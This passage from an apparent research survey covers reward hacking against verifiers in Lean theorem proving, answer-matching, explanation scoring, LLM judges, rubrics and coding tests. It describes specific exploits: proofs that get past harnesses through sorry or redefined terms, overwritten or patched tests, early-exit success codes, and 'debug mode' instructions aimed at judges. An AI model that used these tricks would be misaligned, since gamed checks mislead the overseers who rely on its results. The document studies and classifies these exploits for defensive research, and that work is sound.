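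In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) later measured how much such proofs inflated the smaller model's score. They used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix, and a harness that searched each proof for the word "sorry", which apply? doesn't contain. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and discarded the proofs that depended on sorryAx. The table shows how many PutnamBench problems were solved with independent attempts and with a tree search that concentrates attempts on promising approaches.

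| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Tree search found more real proofs and more false ones. The false proofs differ slightly from Zhu's example because Lean could list their axioms, which means their theorems were in the environment.

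The evidence doesn't support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' general conclusion that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Vamshi and Yang ran the same audit on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, and found no proofs that depended on sorryAx. Even the DeepSeek model used the trick narrowly. The trick can "prove" any theorem, so by Li and colleagues' account of universality it could have spread to every problem. Yet in its highest-scoring run, the model failed about 93% of PutnamBench, even with the false proofs counted as solutions. On 200 physics problems, it produced the suspicious pattern for only one, and that attempt didn't compile. The model seems to have learned the trick as part of how it handles cardinal numbers, not as a general method of passing the check.

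### Trusting the compiler

Some proofs consist mainly of a long calculation. With the tactic "decide", the kernel does the calculation itself, which can be slow. "native_decide" instead compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it, and has the kernel accept the result as an axiom.

A proof that uses native_decide depends on the whole compiler and on any faster versions it substitutes for library functions. Suppose a library defines f(n) = n, but the faster version mistakenly returns 0 when n is 1. The kernel can prove from the definition that f(1) = 1, while native_decide can prove that f(1) = 0. Together they give 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that such faults have produced proofs of False, and they recommend that harnesses forbid native_decide or restrict it carefully.

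Forbidding native_decide also rejects good proofs. The report on LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model discussed below, includes an example that uses native_decide to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, which is true and easy to prove in other ways. Rejecting such a proof is a false negative, but it probably does little harm in training. A prover could learn to avoid the tactic, just as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid a formatting mark that the verifier rejected.

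### An editable context

The text around a theorem can change what the theorem means. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat Team (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model with a harness that checked whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The harness let the model edit the rest of the file because long proofs often need helper lemmas, which are smaller theorems proved along the way. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the pass rate jumped, and the team investigated and found nine kinds of cheating.

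They illustrate these with a 2025 Putnam problem about a nonempty set S of positive whole numbers. Whenever S contains n, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that S contains every positive whole number.

One cheat adds a line above the theorem that redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. The theorem's wording stays the same, but proving it is now trivial. S contains some number n, and every positive number now "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so S contains every positive number. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, which needs no extra axioms. Another cheat declares False as an axiom and derives the theorem from it. A third puts the command "#exit" above the theorem, so that Lean stops processing the file before it reaches the theorem. The harness allowed these edits, though it is debatable whether they count as tampering.

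The team wrote a program that converts the Lean code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and compares the tree with the original problem to find forbidden changes. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The hacking model and the repaired model then each wrote proofs for 1,024 training cases. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it.

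| Verification layer | Hacking model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax tree shows no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The original harness would have accepted 999 of the hacking model's proofs. The syntax check rejected 713 of these (71%) as hacks. The repaired model scored much worse under the original harness but wrote far more proofs that passed every check.

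The LongCat Team say that the repair effectively suppressed cheating, which is true of the training reward, but the repaired model still cheated. The original harness would have accepted 702 of its proofs, and 203 of those (29%) failed the syntax check. The model had trained with the new reward for only 16 steps, so the share might have fallen further with more training. The table also omits the model at step 80, so it doesn't show whether the hacking model lost the ability to find some proofs or the repaired model gained more.

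### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can also be valid, with a fixed context and only standard axioms, and still fail the intended task because someone translated the problem incorrectly. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean, has a short example. The original problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive whole number n, adding up the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n gives

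Σ a_d = 2ⁿ

and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. For n = 1, the equation gives a₁ = 2. For n = 2, it gives a₁ + a₂ = 4, so a₂ = 2. For n = 3, it gives a₁ + a₃ = 8, so a₃ = 6. The claim holds in each case, but proving it for every n takes some work.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the Lean version leaves out the word "positive" and so allows n to be 0. In Lean, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so the left side is an empty sum, equal to 0, and the right side is 2⁰ = 1. The theorem therefore assumes that 0 = 1, which makes it trivial, because any conclusion follows from that assumption, including that n does not divide a_n. Adding the condition n > 0 repairs the statement.

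To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects and formally proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Several versions contain the same problems, and many of the flags are only warnings, such as a division with no condition ruling out zero, so neither number is an error rate. Half of the 398 are unsound axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The checks also can't detect a statement that is mathematically sound but formalises the wrong question.

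Mistranslation can make a problem harder as well as easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems whose formal versions were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Unprovable statements lower scores and, in training, give no reward. A statement that is too weak has the opposite effect. One problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but a widely used Lean version drops the second part. Correcting the weakened statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the pass rates of the provers tested.

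Weak statements can also affect training. Ren and colleagues trained on automatically translated problems and on half of miniF2F, one of the benchmarks in the audit. If a translated problem contains a contradiction, a proof that exploits it earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. Looking for contradictions is a legitimate way to prove things, so a model that does this is not necessarily cheating. It can even be useful. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof that solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then.

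Language models can help find mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known defects, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to read the statement.

### What the repairs can settle

The simplest fix is to list the axioms behind each proof with Lean's "#print axioms" command. The list shows sorryAx, any custom axiom, and a compiler axiom if the proof uses native_decide. If the theorem is missing, as in Zhu's example, there is nothing to list, so the harness has to treat a missing theorem as a failure. Rute advises against building a checker on this command because it is part of Lean's user interface and could have bugs.

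Keeping the context fixed prevents a model from redefining "divides", but a ban on all additions also blocks useful helper lemmas. The LongCat syntax check allows lemmas and looks for forbidden changes, so it might miss a kind of cheating the team hadn't thought of.

A tool called comparator avoids this problem by comparing the statements as Lean interprets them. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a person first writes the correct statement in a trusted "challenge" file. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in an isolated sandbox that limits what the code can do. It checks that the theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The model can add any number of helper lemmas.

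Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. The documentation suggests that it would, because comparator requires the kernel to accept the named theorem, and in Zhu's example no such theorem exists. The table shows which errors each repair should catch.

| Accepted error | Axiom list | Fixed context | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| apply? leaves no theorem | Yes, if a missing theorem counts as a failure | No | Yes |
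| native_decide relies on a faulty library function | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model redefines "divides" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The original statement assumes 0 = 1 | No | No | No |

Comparator can't catch the last error because the mistake is in the challenge file. It also can't fully check challenges that leave a definition for the model to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the model has to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining an answer, meant to be either True or False, and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. But the model can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for all such challenges.

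Finally, comparator relies on the kernel, which has occasionally had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar exploited one of them in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could get a false proof past comparator. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an attacker had to send a specially built definition straight to the kernel, because the front end would have rejected it. An ordinary proof attempt is therefore unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The developers had a fix ready one hour after the bug report, and patched versions of Lean followed after a colleague reviewed it.

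The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel that comparator can use as a second check. It exploited an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Using two kernels still makes a false proof harder to construct, because it has to exploit a different bug in each, but both need to be up to date.

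## Explanations, final answers and judged answers

Unlike a proof checker, which examines every step of an argument, a verifier that only matches final answers also accepts right answers reached by invalid reasoning.

### Right answers by invalid reasoning

In one problem, a point goes through repeated rounds of three moves: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift of 2 units up, and a reflection in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. A model trained on final answers mistook each move for a whole round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right, because one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and the next sends it back to (x, y), so any even number of rounds leaves the point where it began.

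In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps with a reward of 1 for a right final answer. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then read its solutions to competition problems. Of 403 right answers, 152 (38%) had unsound reasoning. The count covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training made unsound reasoning more common.

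The flaws varied in seriousness. The most common was skipping a condition, such as dividing by an unknown without checking that it isn't zero, which many teachers would treat as a minor lapse. Other solutions used invalid arithmetic that happened to give the right answer, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Mang and colleagues were most concerned about "miracle steps", where the right result appears after working that doesn't lead to it. For example, a solution might derive x = −827 and then give the correct value, 73, on the next line.

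They suspect that the model remembers some answers from its earlier training. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning, and gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with unsound reasoning. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with unsound reasoning, although it often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to judge. The problems were chosen to provoke this failure, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

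Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning itself by training a second small model to score each whole solution from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme, or rubric, written for that problem. Training on this score cut the number of miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

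The annotators' labels suggest a smaller improvement. Annotators judged the solutions unsound for 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers, or 33%, compared with 38% before. The 71% figure covers only one type of flaw and leaves out any solution that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions. Gemini also judged strictly, missing only 9 unsound solutions but wrongly flagging 93 of 555 sound ones.

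### Explanations with a computable true score

Mang and colleagues needed people or another model to judge whether reasoning was sound. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the true score of every explanation, so they could see the reward diverge from the true score during training.

The task uses access policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Ten features describe each request, including the sender's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These features can combine to form 124,416 different requests. The model receives the policy, the request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program then identifies the features that the explanation names.

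A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a policy blocks exactly those emails that contain credentials and go to a public website. For a blocked email, the credentials and the destination form the only minimal sufficient reason. Adding the sender's role keeps the set sufficient but makes it no longer minimal. Because the program can try every combination of features, it can find every minimal sufficient reason for every decision.

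Let E be the features that the explanation names and R the features that appear in at least one minimal reason. The true score combines two quantities:

precision P = |E ∩ R| / |E|

recall Q = the largest share of any one minimal reason that E covers

true score = 2PQ / (P + Q)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. This measures how faithful an explanation is to the access policy's reasons. It doesn't measure whether the explanation reflects the model's own reasoning.

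Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each version for 150 steps. Every run started from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731 on 96 test requests. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs. A step has no signal if all eight sampled explanations earn the same reward.

| What the training verifier rewards | True score after training | Features named, start to end | Steps with no signal |
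|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency of the named features | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall, without precision | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| The true score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 | 0, 0 |
| The true score, computed from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 | 16, 4 |
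| The true score, with related features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 | 9, 12 |
| The true score, with a language model identifying the features | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 26 |

The sufficiency check produced the clearest hacking. In the first run, the check's score on the test requests ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Adding features can't make a sufficient set insufficient, and naming all ten always passes. Padding therefore works on every request, so it has a universality of 1 in Li and colleagues' terms.

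Near the end of training, the model explained why the policy had blocked an intern's email. Its explanation named eight features, including the intern's two earlier violations, but only three mattered. The sufficiency check scored the explanation 1.00, but its true score was 0.55, based on a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1. The padded explanations were not longer than earlier ones, so a length limit would not have prevented the padding.

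The recall check has the same weakness, because naming every feature always covers a minimal reason. The score from this check ended at 0.974, while the true score was 0.692.

The check on the decision failed differently. The prompt already states the decision, so almost every explanation repeated it correctly and earned full reward. The model therefore learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score ended at 0.714, close to where it started.

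Three of the degraded verifiers did little or no harm. Under GRPO, a verifier that scores every explanation of a request too low by the same amount produces the same advantages as an accurate one. When one rule was missing from the verifier's policy, its scores ended more than 0.3 below the true ones, but the models still learned to give good reasons. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore argue that how a verifier ranks explanations matters more than the scores themselves, and they measure the ranking before training. The language model also did no harm in its single run, but its task was easier than most judges' because it only identified which features an explanation named, and a formula calculated the score.

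The paper's title is a little too broad. An optimistic verifier scores answers above their true worth on average. The verifier that merged related features was slightly optimistic but did little damage. The check on the decision was more optimistic, but the model didn't learn to exploit it because the reward was already at its maximum. Optimism leads to hacking when the verifier overrates something the model can do more of.

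Random errors did about as much damage as padding, but they affected most of the explanations. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of the explanations contain an error. With a 5% chance, the true score reached 0.821. The high error rate may explain the apparent conflict with Plesner and colleagues' finding that training tolerates a lot of noise.

### What replicated

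Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the experiment with different settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten new comparisons, the model trained on sufficiency named more features and ended with a lower true score than the one trained on the true score. The difference in true scores exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten. Rewarding recall without precision again led to padding, and the model again stopped learning from the check on the decision.

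The size of the damage did not replicate. Training on sufficiency originally produced a true score 0.218 lower than training on the true score did, but in the new runs the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers varied the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the length of training, and none of these explained the difference. These figures also compare two trained models, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the true score fell during training, as the strict definition of reward hacking requires.

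They also tested the original models on five public access policies not used in training. The model trained on sufficiency still named nearly every feature. Its average true score, 0.779, was the highest of the six models compared, but the differences were within the margin of error. When most features are relevant, padding lowers precision only slightly, so even the exact score can fail to reveal it.

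The exact score also has a gap, because it measures which features an explanation names but not what the explanation says about them. One model, trained with a 30% misreading rate, wrote that a rule had blocked a request and also that the system "defaults to allowing" it. The explanation's precision of 3/7 and recall of 1 give exactly its true score of 0.60, so the contradiction did not lower the score.

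### Judges that accept empty answers

Most written answers have no computable true score, so a language model has to judge them. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that improving a judge's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. They used a rule-based checker for mathematics answers and passed the answers it rejected to a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the judge for this task raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

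They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version of the judge. With the fine-tuned version, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's checks on samples of the answers showed no matching improvement. The model had started to submit a single symbol, such as "{", or long strings of gibberish. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell and training eventually collapsed. The model trained with the original judge did not have these problems.

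Huang and colleagues also tested several judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and instructions addressed to the judge. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate for empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered it for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. The model trained with the original judge used neither trick, although that judge accepted both and accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned one did. A test like this can therefore reveal a gap in a judge without showing whether a model will find it. Two judges trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did much better, accepting at most 1.1% of the answers in any of the six main categories.

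Zhao and colleagues found that stock phrases that introduce reasoning but never supply it can also win approval. Judges that reason before deciding don't fully solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the models learned outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness found at Meta, in a benchmark where agents use the apps on a simulated phone. In its search tasks, an agent looks up information and sends the user an answer, which a language model judge compares with the correct one. During reinforcement learning, one agent began to put increasingly complex code in its messages. When asked which contact shared the most events with the user, it sent template code instead of a name. The judge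 accepted such messages until the researchers added a separate check on message style.

The finished Gaia2 verifier, which combines exact checks with a judge, agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs, compared with 72% for a judge alone. But a verifier can do well on a fixed set of answers and still be exploited by a model trained against it, as happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

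Some biases are harder for a model to discover than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying this by planting known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. The biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

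### Judge errors and missing criteria

Developers often give the judge a rubric of weighted criteria for what a good answer should contain. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. A bad answer can earn a high reward if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves one out.

Suppose a medical rubric has a criterion that asks for a drug's dose and its side effects. If the judge gives credit for the dose alone, the fault is in the judge, and a better judge can fix it. But if the answer gives both and also contains a made-up claim about a dangerous interaction with another drug, even a perfect judge will give it full marks when no criterion penalises false claims. Only a better rubric can fix that.

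In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not affect the training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

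A rising share doesn't by itself prove that the model was learning to exploit the judge, because the share would also rise if the model ran out of real improvements to make. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, so the model was getting more undeserved credit. This fits the results on an outside medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

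The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often: they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required content, and when it was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

To find out what the rubrics omitted, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

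About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly.

This is good evidence that the medical rubric missed things the panel cared about, because the judges were the same in both comparisons. It is weaker evidence that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a rebalanced rubric and ran each configuration only once. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

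### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

A program that checks answers can also leave out a requirement. Instruction-following tests often take an ordinary request and add a constraint that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The program checks only whether the answer meets that constraint, not whether it fulfills the request.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model was asked a question without a constraint, it wrote a substantive explanation, and three judge models gave it an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response passed the constraint check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

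Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the constraint check as the reward. On a separate benchmark, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. In all three pairs of published OLMo 3 models compared, constraint scores were also higher and quality was lower after RLVR. Those models were trained on other tasks too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the constraint check caused this pattern.

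For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor on the right concerns whether the response meets the constraint, and the second concerns how likely the response would be if the request had no constraint. The verifier checks only the first. Yoon and colleagues estimate the second from the probability that the original model assigns to the response. Directly rewarding this probability led to repeated phrases, which are highly predictable but don't answer anything, so the researchers reward it only within a range. The lower limit is the probability of the original model's own response to the request with the constraint, and the upper limit is the probability of its response to the request without the constraint.

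A response within the range that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1, added to the verifier's reward. A response below the range earns only the verifier's reward, and one above it earns nothing. The five numbers alone could still earn 1, but a proper answer with five numbers in it could earn 1.1. GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong signal. If all eight responses in a group meet the constraint, their advantages are all zero under the verifier's reward alone. If four of them also earn the bonus, those four have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1.

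With the bonus, average quality stayed at 4.59 and the constraint score rose to 34.64, an increase less than half as large as with the constraint check alone. The method assumes the original model already answers the request well. If it doesn't, a response can earn the bonus by resembling a bad answer.

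## Cases on the border between tampering and gap exploitation

The judges and constraint checks that accepted bad answers were working as built, so those cases are plain gap exploitation. Other exploits are harder to classify. Helff and colleagues contrast listing the trains with "overt manipulation", and their examples of explicit reward hacking include overwriting unit tests, patching a scoring function and making a program stop early. But "overt manipulation" refers both to where an exploit acts and to how easy it is to notice.

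### Location and visibility

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the reward process | The model rewrites test.py to return True for any expression | The model changes one expected value in a long test file |
| Acts only in the answer | The model lists the eastbound trains by name | The model writes the list as a rule about particular cars |

Quietly changing a test file is manipulation, though it isn't overt. *The Verification Horizon* names other places where a model can make a quiet change, such as stored snapshots and the sample data that tests load. A bare list of trains is overt, but it doesn't change the verifier.

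How conspicuous a hack is may also affect whether it spreads to other models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems graded by pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. Some models learned to end the program early with a success code. Others submitted a configuration file that made pytest report failed tests as passed. The researchers then gave other models three passing submissions from these models as reference code. After seeing examples from a model that mainly used the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its own submissions, compared with 18.0% after examples from a model that mainly exited early. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 69.1% and 21.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread further because it looks like ordinary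 test set-up. However, the examples came from two different models, so other differences in their code may have contributed.

Visibility also depends on where an observer looks. An early exit is easy to spot in the code, but the two models that favoured it almost never mentioned it in their written reasoning. About 30% of the two Qwen models' hacks were hidden or disguised in their reasoning. Since an exploit can be obvious to someone reading the code and invisible to someone reading only the reasoning, visibility can't define tampering.

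### A rescoring criterion

This reference uses its own working criterion, based on the published definitions. When an answer earned a reward despite failing the intended task, scoring the same answer with an untouched verifier shows where the reward came from. If the answer still earns the reward, the verifier had a gap; otherwise, the reward came from tampering.

A verifier is "untouched" if it stays as its designers built it until it has recorded the reward. Rerunning the grader in a fresh environment only approximates an untouched verifier, because the submitted code may alter the fresh copy too.

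*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) gives the closest published definition. It compares the reward that reaches the training algorithm with the reward that the developers defined in writing. Bad behaviour is gaming if it scores well under the written definition, and tampering if it scores badly under that definition but the actual reward is high. Rescoring replaces the written definition with a verifier that someone can run.

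*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) measures something similar in a simulated world where an agent collects apples. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Corruption is the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads from them. If the system writes 1 and the agent moves a block so that it reads 5, the corruption is 4. One agent trained on this reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

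Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the blocks need. Similarly, rescoring can show that a changed process produced the reward, but not whether the change was deliberate.

Hu and colleagues also score each submission twice, but their second evaluator is stricter than the first. It runs the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly and compares the results as text. A reward that disappears under the stricter evaluator may have come from either tampering or a gap. The strict evaluator may also reject a program for a reason unrelated to cheating, so Hu and colleagues count a hack only if they also find one of the known tricks in the code. Some programs passed both evaluators by hard-coding the answers to the test cases, which exploits a gap the two evaluators share.

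The rescoring criterion identifies the source of an undeserved reward, but it doesn't detect every attempt to tamper. Suppose a model edits the tests, but its wrong program would have passed the original tests anyway. Rescoring doesn't change the reward, so the case is classified as a gap, although the model also tampered. Comparing the test files with the originals would still reveal the edit.

### Seven hard cases

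| Exploit | Does the reward survive an untouched verifier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests | No | Tampering |
| Patching a scorer that runs in the same process | No | Tampering |
| Exiting early with a success code | No, if the verifier includes the test runner | Tampering, but a gap if the verifier is only the script that reads the code |
| Returning an object that equals everything | Yes | Gap |
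| Redefining a term above the theorem | Yes, if the whole file is the answer | Gap, but tampering if the context belongs to the verifier |
| Addressing text to a judge | Yes | Gap |
| Faking a camera image | Only if the verifier excludes the camera | Either |

**Overwritten tests** are the clearest case. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking in a similar setup, where a model has write access to the evaluator and can therefore earn high scores with any solution. Restoring the original evaluator removes the undeserved reward.

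**A patched scorer** isn't fixed by running a fresh copy if the scorer imports the submission into its own Python process, because the submission can again replace the comparison function with one that always returns True. The reward disappears only if the scorer runs in a process that the submission can't reach. The criterion therefore classes this case as tampering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also classes patched functions as tampering, and it has a separate category for answers that exploit weak parsers or proxy measures.

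**An early exit** is closer to the border. Pytest returns a success code when every test passes, but a submission can end the process and return that code before pytest records a failure. This interrupts the test runner, which is tampering if the runner belongs to the verifier. However, the script that reads the exit code is intact and does not check that the tests ran. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, treats this problem as tampering with the grader, but part of its remedy is a stricter check that gives a step nothing if a group runs fewer tests than it declares.

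**An object that compares equal to everything**, like the one GPT-5 wrote for the Django test, leaves every part of the verifier unchanged. Under the criterion, it therefore exploits a gap, which a text comparison can close. This classification departs from common usage, since Hu and colleagues group such objects with early exits and configuration files as ways to manipulate evaluation.

**An edited proof context** can be tampering or gap exploitation, depending on what counts as the answer. In the LongCat training run, the model redefined "divides" in the file it submitted. The harness accepted the whole file as the answer, so an untouched harness would accept it again, and the redefinition exploited a gap. If the model had been allowed to submit only the proof, changing the definitions above it would have been tampering.

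**Text addressed to a judge** is usually gap exploitation rather than tampering by this criterion. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) distinguishes instructions to the judge, such as a claim that debug mode is active and it must return "Yes", from a finished verdict inserted in the answer. Neither changes the judge's parameters or prompt, and a fresh copy would read the same text. In a training run by Zhao and colleagues, a model's answers collapsed into empty openers such as "Solution", which an unaltered judge kept rewarding. An instruction to the judge exploits the same kind of weakness more directly. It would count as tampering if the judge had a memory and the instruction affected how it scored later answers, because a fresh judge would score those answers differently.

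**A faked camera image** can be gap exploitation or tampering, depending on whether the verifier includes the camera. Everitt and colleagues compare the fake diamonds in one version of the grid to small pictures taped to the camera lens. If the verifier is only the program that counts diamonds in an image, it has a gap, because it gives identical images the same reward. If the verifier includes the camera, the agent tampered with it, because cleaning the lens would remove both the diamonds and the reward.

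A picture held in front of the camera is even harder to classify, because a camera that hasn't been tampered with would photograph it too. Everitt and colleagues still treat this as input tampering. They define the normal relationship between the world and the image by the features that matter to the task, such as whether a diamond is present, and the picture breaks that relationship. Under the rescoring criterion, this case counts as tampering only if the untouched verifier includes a clear view of the goal area.

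Everitt and colleagues also note that it is easy to query a reward function with a chosen input, but not easy to query the process that turns the world into that input. Rescoring is therefore practical for a file of code but often impossible for a physical task, because someone would have to recreate the scene.

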